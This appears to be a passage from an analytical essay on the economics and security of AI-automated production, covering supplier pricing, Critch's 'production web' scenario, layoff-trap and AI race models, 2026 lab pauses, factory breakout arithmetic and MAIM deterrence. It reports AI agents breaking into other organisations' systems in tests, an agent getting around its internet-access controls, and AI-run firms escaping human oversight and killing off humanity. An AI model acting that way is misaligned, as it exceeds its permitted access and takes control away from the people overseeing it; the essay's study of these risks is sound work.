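Suppose the old method costs $10 a unit, AI cuts labour to $2 a unit, F is $640,000 and σ is 3. With no access fee, the supplier can charge $8 per unit. This brings the manufacturer's unit cost back to $10, so its customers pay as much as before, although machines now do most of the work. If the supplier instead charges an access fee of $360,000, the usage fee can be at most $10 × 0.8 − $2 = $6. Products become 20% cheaper, but each firm has to recover $1 million of fixed costs instead of $640,000, so the market supports 36% fewer firms. (This example holds wages and incomes fixed, unlike the full model.) If a government banned the access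 fee, the supplier could raise the usage fee back to $8. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators need to control both fees.

Displaced workers can lose twice in this model. They move into other industries, where the extra competition for jobs lowers wages. If the supplier then raises its fees, goods become more expensive. A higher price for a machine normally helps the workers it replaces, but here manufacturers don't rehire anyone because AI still costs no more than the old method. Athey and Scott Morton derive this "double harm" under particular conditions, such as consumers spending a large enough share of their income on the automated industry's goods, and they don't estimate how likely those conditions are. The losses would be smaller if the supplier's profits stayed in the country and many people shared them.

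Competition among AI suppliers would limit their fees, and Athey and Scott Morton think open models might do so too. They also suggest that a country could bargain with a foreign supplier by controlling access to the country's data or financial system, a national form of Galbraith's countervailing power. They warn that the country's position could weaken over time. Once it has lost the factories and skills that the old method needed, it can no longer credibly threaten to go back, and the supplier can charge more.

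### What can't customers punish?

Competition gives producers a reason to offer customers a better deal, but it does much less to stop them from influencing politics. Rival robot makers may all want lower taxes, weaker safety rules or a ban on imports. Having several owners does make lobbying harder to organise. If a new law would be worth $100 million to the industry and lobbying for it costs $30 million, a monopolist would lobby. One of five equal firms would gain only $20 million from the law, so it would not lobby alone. But the five could split the cost through a trade association and net $14 million each. Athey and Scott Morton make the related point that concentrated owners, even domestic ones, may have enough political power to make themselves hard to tax.

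Customers also have little reason to punish a producer for harm that falls on someone else. Suppose a $400 safety device on a robot prevents $1,000 of expected damage to the neighbours of the factory that uses it. If the factory doesn't have to pay for the damage, it saves $400 by buying from a rival producer that leaves the device out. A monopolist might leave it out too, but a firm with close rivals can lose sales by including it, so rivalry may make producers less careful.

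Customers have no leverage over a producer that doesn't need their money. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If some machines copy themselves too readily and buyers can't identify them, those machines take over, and eventually the whole economy makes machines while people consume nothing. This is an extreme theoretical case, but a self-sufficient producer that put all its output into expansion would be similarly indifferent to its customers. A producer that used its factories to make weapons could take what it wanted without selling anything, and a rival could not stop it by cutting prices, only perhaps with weapons of its own.

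## Does competition make producers less careful?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described how rivalry could lead a whole economy, without any firm intending it, to a point where producers no longer need customers and can ignore them. Economists and philosophers have modelled narrower problems, in which competing firms replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves, or competing developers cut back on safety. Evidence on whether competition makes firms less careful comes mostly from industries largely unrelated to robotics.

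### The production web

Critch tells his story in the 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with software that studies a company's cash flow and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Several technology companies sell competing versions, and managers find that the software can do most of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every firm adopts it.

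In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms become faster at making deals and increasingly trade with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms supply everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

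People live well for a while because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the software that runs each firm learned its aims from whatever made money early on, and nobody can tell from its parameters what those aims are. The firms start to pay one another in digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Company directors can't tell whether their firms still serve people or merely keep them content. Lawsuits fail because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, and prices have fallen.

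By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, the factories are well defended and people need them to survive. The firms no longer need to keep anyone content. They use up or ruin the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air, and people die out.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, then again with banks that automate to keep up and governments that demand detailed reports. In this third version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. All three versions end the same way. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce drives people out regardless of which firm takes which step, so correcting or closing one firm would achieve little. He compares the firms to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others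 keep going, and it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member.

### Would firms that serve their shareholders do this?

The main objection in the replies to Critch's post is that the story assumes, without saying so, that the firms' AI does not do what shareholders want. A firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food or clean air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its machines. If this is right, the danger comes from firms that lose control of their AI, and reducing competition would do little to help.

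Critch argues that boards can lose control of AI-run companies even when the AI follows their instructions. In Critch's scenario, the AI that runs a company at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to stop holding them. The AI may warn that it will serve them less well, but they accept this because their rivals have made the same choice. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on it, and he cites competition law as one obstacle.

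Much of the disagreement is about how much care slows a firm's growth. If care reduces a firm's growth rate by a fraction x, then by the time its rivals have grown by a factor of G, its size relative to theirs has fallen to G^(−x) times its initial value. The table uses G = 10,000, or about 13 doublings.

| How much care slows the firm's growth | Firm's size relative to its rivals (start = 100%) |
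|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 1% |

In one reply's example, a firm reinvests 95% of its income while others reinvest 99%. That slows its growth by about 4%, so its size relative to the others would fall to about 69% of what it was. The reply estimates a loss of about half, which is a little too high. Supporting people probably belongs near the top of the table, because feeding and housing everyone would take a tiny part of output once it has grown enormously.

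Critch agrees that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He worries about the earlier period, when a firm that checks its AI's decisions might be much slower than one that doesn't. He also expects that people who want influence will copy the most ruthless firms or invest in them, regardless of those firms' values. His critic asked why the ruthless firms would be ahead if the others also reinvest, and Critch didn't settle the point. Nobody has measured how much human oversight would slow an automated firm, and the production web is a serious danger only if the slowdown is well above a few percent.

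### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a different competitive pressure. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers with machines reduces spending at every firm in its market.

In their model, N identical firms each have the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a friction k sets how fast the difficulty rises. Workers who lose their jobs spend less. The sales that the whole industry loses for each automated task are

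ℓ = w × (share of wages spent on the industry's goods) × (share of lost income that workers don't recover)

The firms split the industry's sales equally. A firm that automates a task therefore keeps all of s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. If α is the fraction of its tasks that it automates, it stops when s − ℓ/N = kα, which gives

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Firms that chose together to maximise their total profit would count all the lost sales:

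α = (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, workers spend half their wages in the industry, and workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income. Then s = 0.70 and ℓ = 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Setting k = 1 gives the following results.

| Firms | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per task, as a share of the wage | Workers' income compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
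| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

A monopolist automates 35% of tasks, and any number of firms would choose the same share if they decided together. When very many firms compete, they automate twice as much. They gain nothing from it, because friction and lost sales offset the entire saving, and their workers lose almost half their income.

Foreseeing the lost sales doesn't help the firms, because each one's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that holds back loses the saving from automation and still suffers most of the lost sales. If three of the five firms agreed to hold back, they would automate 49% of their tasks while the other two stayed at 63%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the loss it causes rivals, which would be 0.28 with five firms.

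The result depends on several assumptions, including that workers who lose their jobs don't recover all their income. If they found equally well-paid work, ℓ would be zero, and firms would automate 70% of tasks whether they competed or cooperated. If the new jobs paid more, competing firms would automate too little.

The assumed share of wages that workers spend on their own industry's goods, one half, looks high for most manufacturers. If carmakers' workers spent 5% of their wages on cars, ℓ would be 0.035, and the carmakers' joint optimum would be 66.5%, barely below the 70% that very many competitors would choose. Most of the lost spending would have gone to other industries, so a monopoly in car production would be little better than competition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that a model of one industry understates the loss to the whole economy.

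The doubling of automation also depends on friction, k. When k = 0.5, very many competing firms would automate everything, while firms acting together would do best to automate 70%. Once k falls to 0.35, firms acting together would also automate everything, so cooperation no longer protects any jobs and the gap disappears.

The most serious objection is that interest rates would adjust. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In a well-functioning economy, interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed those savings and spent them, so demand would move elsewhere instead of vanishing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but reply that the loss of demand is real if interest rates are already near zero or if workers who lose their jobs can't borrow to get through the change. Their model has no interest rate, so it can't show how often those conditions hold.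 They also acknowledge that layoffs on the scale the model requires have not happened. Their argument would weaken if production became self-replicating, because factories would then buy much of what other factories made.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, change one assumption and get a different kind of trap. In their model, a firm that keeps its full team earns more from each extra customer, because people can customise and check the work. Suppose automation would save half of a team's $1 million annual cost, and a full team earns an extra 30 cents for every dollar of market size. If all firms keep their teams, wages support a market of, say, $1.8 million per firm, and each team earns an extra $540,000, which is more than the $500,000 that automation would save. If all firms automate, the market shrinks to $1.5 million per firm. A full team would then earn an extra $450,000,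 which is less than its extra $500,000 cost, so no firm wants to rebuild its team.

Either outcome can last, and firms' expectations of one another can decide which they reach. Firms that trusted one another to keep their teams would have no reason to cut their own, unlike firms in the layoff trap. But Banerjee and Wang have in mind local services such as law offices and design studios. A car body rarely sells for more because a person welded it, so the layoff trap probably describes most factories better.

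### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully competitors develop a dangerous technology, whereas the layoff trap is about how much firms automate. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

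A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at e = 0 it is as good as the team's own.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × safety, so the gain is (d/μ) × e × safety. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/N of cases that the team would have won anyway, or d/N. Setting the two equal gives

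safety = μ / (N × e)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, while a wider range of skill raises it, because cutting corners then does less to change who wins.

If every team's skill is public, the leader's lead over the second-best team limits how careful it can be. With a lead of D and enmity e, its safety is D/e, again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1.

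| Teams | Skill from 0 to 1, unknown | Skill from 0 to 1, public | Skill from 0 to 4, unknown | Skill from 0 to 4, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

Moving from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. Halving enmity doubles safety until safety reaches 1, so the 80% in the first column would fall to 60%. Information can also increase the danger, an effect that the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. When skill matters a lot, two teams that know nothing about their skill take full precautions, because abandoning them would make disaster certain and only modestly improve a team's odds of winning. If the teams learn that they are almost equally skilled, both reduce their precautions, because a small cut in safety could decide the race.

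When every team cuts precautions, none becomes more likely to win on average. *Racing to the Precipice* treats the teams alike, so each still wins one race in N, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. With five teams and unknown skill between 0 and 1, a team has a 0.2 chance of winning and a 0.2 chance that the winner avoids disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all took full precautions.

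The model also implies that a team that knows it is behind takes fewer precautions than the leader. The title of an experiment with human participants, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests the same, though a simplified game is weak evidence about how companies behave.

The model's most doubtful assumption for manufacturers is that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A fire in a robot factory mostly harms its owner, who therefore has more reason to be careful than the model predicts. Pollution, or a robot design that criminals could misuse, mostly harms outsiders, whom the model leaves out, so producers would have less reason to be careful.

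### Do larger dangers make rivals stop?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors might not slow down even when the danger is great, because the loss from a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out when each competitor compares its options. Suppose deploying first is worth $100 billion to a company, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $10 trillion. If the company expects its rival to deploy anyway, its expected loss is $1 trillion whether it goes first or not. Going first is then better by $100 billion, however large the catastrophe would be.

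The cancellation is exact only if waiting does not reduce the risk. If the company lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% by waiting, it would avoid $100 billion in expected losses, as much as the prize is worth. So the conclusion depends heavily on whether each competitor believes its own care reduces the risk.

A later model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates these motives. In it, three AI developers divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. Going slower gives safety research more time, but each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main scenario, racing developers pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common research limit that best serves all three, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

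The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents his numbers as illustrations. His breakdown of the causes is more useful than the totals. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A developer might pass up a reduction of up to 0.0075, less than a tenth as much, because it is impatient and counts only a third of the danger. The rest of the haste must come from the contest for the commercial prize. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes, the contest explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at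 full speed is 25%.

Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors make each one race harder, but only if the total danger at a given level of effort doesn't depend on the number of competitors. If every additional developer brings a danger of its own, each may do less research as the number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

Gan's result on openness qualifies the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added, so all would slow to the pace of the common limit. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues let teams see who is ahead, while Gan lets them share the knowledge that puts someone ahead. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can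 read it too. In manufacturing, sharing designs would also leave differences in capacity unchanged, so a firm with ten times the factories would stay ahead of a rival with the same blueprints.

Seeing each other's progress can also help competitors who meet repeatedly to hold back. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, presumably because neither can check that the other is doing so. Rivals need the same kind of visibility to keep prices high together. In the model, the firms race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high, contrary to the argument that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter.

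### Evidence from car inspections and hospitals

Some of the best evidence on how competition affects care comes from garages that test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. The garages could not compete freely on price, but they could compete by being lenient, even though passing a car that should fail is illegal. Motorists want their cars to pass, and the pollution mostly harms other people.

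Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which fits the explanation that motorists switched to more lenient garages. Bennett and colleagues observed existing garages and did not assign competitors at random, so some of the difference could come from the places where garages cluster. Still, the size of the data and the evidence on lost customers make this a fairly convincing case of competition weakening a safeguard.

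Competition led to better care in English hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) examined a 2006 reform that let patients choose where to have treatment while the government set the prices. After the reform, death rates fell more at hospitals that faced more competition, and those hospitals did not spend more.

Both industries had restricted prices, so firms competed on quality. They differ in who benefits from care, since patients want a safe hospital but motorists don't necessarily want a strict test. Competition among robot makers could therefore improve what buyers notice, such as reliability and their staff's safety. It would probably do less for people living near the factory, as in the earlier example of the $400 safety device. Critch acknowledges that the effect of competition varies by industry, citing Hunt (2020), who found precedents for races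 to the top and the middle as well as to the bottom.

There is no comparable study of automated factories. A useful one would compare robot-using firms that have many close rivals with those that have few, looking at accident rates or skipped tests. It would also have to account for firm size, since a large firm can spread the cost of a safety team over more output.

### AI developers in 2026

Developers of advanced AI are a more recent test case, although they are not manufacturers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if rivals kept going. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race models predict, because the company's caution now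 depends on its position in the race.

Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. It then put a two-week pause on the training that prepared its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

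Anthropic had incidents of its own, including breaches of three organisations by its models during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

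These pauses are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic version of the race argument, in which companies never stop. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals were still working. But the pauses followed incidents that investigators could trace to particular companies. The press, an injured company and soon a US senator were asking questions about the Hugging Face attack, so carrying on as before also had disadvantages for OpenAI. The pledge that Anthropic dropped covered dangers that had not yet caused harm. Companies face much less outside pressure over such dangers, so they have less to offset their fear of falling behind.

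It is hard to say how far this applies to factories. A manufacturer that stops an automated line still has to pay for it, whereas an AI developer that stops training can use its chips for other work or to serve more customers. At a 10% interest rate, the $100 million line in the earlier example costs about $1.4 million a month whether or not it runs, so a manufacturer could be more tempted to keep going after a minor failure. But a manufacturer can often stop one robot cell and leave the rest of the plant running, which is cheaper than withdrawing a model that thousands of customers use. Factories whose robots depend on a developer's model could also be forced to stop if the developer paused the model after an accident elsewhere.

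## Can rival producers deter one another by threats?

Competition does little to restrain a producer that no longer needs customers, but rivals might still restrain it by threatening to harm it. Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by convincing them that it would probably fail or do them more harm than good. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the 1950s. Whether it would work between owners of automated factories depends mostly on how far one owner could get ahead before the others reacted.

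### Small leads and factories that copy themselves

The engineer K. Eric Drexler raised the problem in a 1986 book about assemblers, the self-copying machines behind molecular manufacturing. Drexler (2006) argues in the updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, that the first state with assemblers could create a decisive military force at unprecedented speed, because the assemblers could multiply within days and engineers could have the weapon designs ready beforehand. The new edition's preface drops the tiny self-copying machines as needlessly complex and describes desktop factories instead. A 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products within hours, so the number of factories could still double very quickly if those products included more factories.

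Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, doubted that any state would get so far ahead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that reaching the technology a few years early would be very expensive, so others would not be far behind. He expected several states to have it at about the same time and thought that a balance between equals would also be unstable.

Gubrud uses two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a small head start brings a large advantage, because each side then wants to start building first. A crisis is unstable if each side wants to strike first because a surprise attack would bring a large advantage. Molecular machines might copy themselves every fifteen minutes, and a state's disadvantage would roughly double with each generation it missed. Even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.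 Once the arsenals were large, they would also mingle in places nobody owns, such as the oceans and orbit, where weapons could reach their targets almost instantly.

Inequality between the rivals would not help, because the weaker side would have a reason to start building in secret and the stronger side would have a reason to attack when it noticed. Gubrud adds that the argument does not depend on molecular machines. The need for human workers now limits how many weapons a country can make, but a fully automated production system could copy itself as molecular machines could, though probably much more slowly.

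In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows molecular manufacturing and that it would be far faster than today's factories, but he finds no argument in Drexler's work that it would arrive suddenly. He guesses that researchers had done 10% to 30% of the work in 27 years without speeding up, which would leave one to three centuries to go. He points out that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, but that did not let the first industrial nation take over the world. He also rejects Drexler's hope that abundance would leave nations little to fight about, since those with less energy, raw material or good designs would still feel poor. One reader replied that AI might speed up the research.

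Hanson's criticism is a good reason to doubt that one state will have a huge lead, because rivals could copy each step of a slow development. It weakens Gubrud's argument less, because that argument already assumes that the rivals are roughly level. Once several producers have fast factories, the danger depends on how quickly the factories can double, even if developing them took a century.

### Breakout in numbers

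A breakout is a producer's rapid switch of capacity to arms or expansion before rivals can respond. Suppose two equal producers can each double their capacity in a time T. One starts to expand, and the other needs a delay D to notice, decide and begin. By then the first has grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

Like the head starts described earlier, this lead then lasts until the leader runs short of energy or materials. The table's last column uses a lead of three to one, an old military rule of thumb for attacking a prepared defender.

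| Doubling time | Lead if the rival responds after 4 weeks | Lead if the rival responds after 13 weeks | Delay that gives a 3-to-1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 19 months |
| 13 weeks | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 21 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 2 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 6 weeks |
| 1 week | 16 to 1 | 8,192 to 1 | 11 days |

Researchers estimate doubling times of one to three years for today's technology. At that pace, a government could hesitate for a year and a half and still be less than three to one behind its rival. With weekly doubling, it would have to respond within days, which few governments could do.

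A producer can also break out by switching its existing factories to weapons. Suppose two producers each own 100,000 armed drones and could each make 20,000 more a week. If one switches four weeks before the other, it will have 180,000 drones to its rival's 100,000. If each had started with only 10,000, it would have 90,000 to its rival's 10,000, a ratio of nine to one. Small arsenals therefore make a breakout more dangerous, and Gubrud doubts that an armed peace at low levels could last without very intrusive inspections. If the rival survives the first weeks and both sides then produce drones for eight more weeks, the ratio falls from nine to one to about 1.5 to one.

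### What would make a balance stable?

Slower doubling and a shorter delay both help. If factories double every four weeks, inspectors who shorten the delay from 13 weeks to four would reduce the lead from 9.5-fold to twofold.

The cost of defence also matters. If stopping a dollar's worth of attacking weapons costs 25 cents, a producer can hold off a rival four times its size, so it can start two doublings late and still defend itself. If it costs two dollars, an attacker half the size of its victim could win, and producers would threaten each other even if neither had a head start. In the war in Ukraine, defenders have fired missiles costing millions of dollars at drones costing tens of thousands, but Ukraine has also developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand.

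Finally, some capacity has to survive a first strike. If an attack destroys 90% of a producer's factories, rebuilding to the old capacity takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years if capacity doubles every year. Spreading factories out makes it harder to destroy them all. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one site, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, it has a 35% chance of destroying all of ten sites and a 0.5% chance of destroying all of fifty. But on average only a tenth of the capacity survives, however many sites there are. A tenth of a country's robot factories might not deter an attacker, whereas a tenth of a nuclear arsenal could still destroy cities.

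Nuclear weapons give a state some protection even if it falls behind in automated production. Gubrud expects them to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular manufacturing is very advanced. After that, deep shelters, masses of interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs might weaken the deterrent, and nuclear states might respond by building many more warheads.

### Sabotage before the rival succeeds

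Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worry that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons that no rival could resist. They expect rivals to sabotage a project to build it before it succeeds, beginning with covert interference and escalating through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. If every state expects this, none should gain by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

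Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, because it relies on prevention rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state can fear sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

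Critics doubt that anyone would know when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear trigger for a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that developers approach automated AI research in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down its power grid.

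A rival's progress is also hard to observe. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that American officials claimed to be surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed far less computing than comparable American models. A government that watches chips and data centres could miss such a breakthrough. It could also mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a rush to build superintelligence when the rival only wanted to offer cloud computing. If a missed breakthrough means permanent defeat, a frightened government may attack on weak evidence.

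The most serious objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way.

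Suppose a state's AI programme costs $100 billion and success would be worth $1 trillion. If sabotage costs the state only its programme, racing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%, so sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter it. If sabotage also caused another $900 billion of damage, a success rate of about 47% would be enough. But damage on that scale means attacking things other than the AI project, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful against a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

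According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM would also require security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main players already believe in it, and that advances in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

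Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND take the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to make the AI industry more resilient so that an attack achieves less, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Which advice is better for factories depends on whether the greater danger is a first strike or a producer breaking out, because resilience discourages the strike but also protects that producer.

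### Are factories easier to watch and disable?

Automated factories are in some ways easier to monitor than AI software. A new factory takes months or years to build, and satellites can see the building, its power lines and the trucks that supply it. Robots are also harder to hide than software, which can be copied onto a memory stick. MIRI recommends setting red lines for AI earlier, at physical things such as chip fabrication and large concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can monitor those more easily. The same reasoning favours watching how fast a producer adds factories, or how many robot joints and magnets it buys.

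A factory's use is harder to monitor than its size. A line that makes delivery drones today could make armed ones next week after a change of software and some parts, and the building would look the same by satellite. The general-purpose robots that make automated production attractive also make this switch quicker. Inspectors would need to see inside. Gubrud thinks states could agree to this, since outsiders can check a promise not to build huge masses of weapons. He warns that such an arrangement might not survive a serious crisis, so states should set it up before one begins.

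Disabling a country's factories would take more work than disabling one AI project, because the country may have thousands of plants and damage to a few would hardly slow production. But the damage would last longer, since a developer can reload a saved model, whereas the owner of a wrecked plant may need years to rebuild it. An attacker might do better to target something the plants share, such as a power grid, a supplier of robot joints or the AI model that runs them. A government might also be more willing to bomb an automated plant if nobody would die.

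### Are two powers safer than five?

International relations scholars had a similar debate in 1964. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each of the two knows whom to watch, responds to the other's moves and loses little if a minor ally changes sides. He later argued that when there are several great powers, each may wait for another to stop an aggressor, or misjudge who would join which side.

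Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They argued that a state with many rivals can give each only part of its attention, and that a quarrel needs a certain amount of attention to grow into a war.

Two powers form one pair that could fight, and five form ten. Each of the five has four rivals, so it can give each a quarter of its attention. Suppose a pair that gives each other full attention has a 1% risk of war each year. If the risk falls in proportion to attention, the total for five powers is about 10 × 0.25% = 2.5%, which is higher than for two. If it falls with the square of attention, the total is about 10 × 0.0625% ≈ 0.6%, which is lower. Deutsch and Singer's argument that more powers make war less likely therefore requires the risk to fall faster than attention does, and nobody has measured whether it does.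 Attention may also stop being scarce if AI can watch every rival at once. Deutsch and Singer concluded that both two-sided and many-sided balance-of-power systems eventually destroy themselves, though they expected two-sided ones to be less stable.

The number of producers also changes what a breakout achieves. Any lead makes one of two equal producers stronger than its rival, but one of five equal producers must double in size twice to match the other four combined. That gives the others more time to respond, but only if they act together. If each waits for another to act first, the response takes longer, as Waltz would expect.

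### Cutting off supplies

Threats to withhold supplies are far more common than threats to bomb factories. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains why some states are better placed to make the first kind of threat. Global networks tend to develop hubs that almost everyone uses, and a state with legal power over a hub can spy on its users or shut some of them out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks because of European sanctions.

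China and the United States tried to deter each other with export restrictions in 2025. In April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki halted production of its Swift car, and Elon Musk said the shortage was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. The two governments reached a truce in June, and by August China's magnet exports were at their highest since January.

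In October China announced wider export rules that covered some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. By the end of the month China had suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States had suspended an extension of its own export controls. This was a sort of mutual deterrence, since each government could stop factories in the other's country and both backed down.

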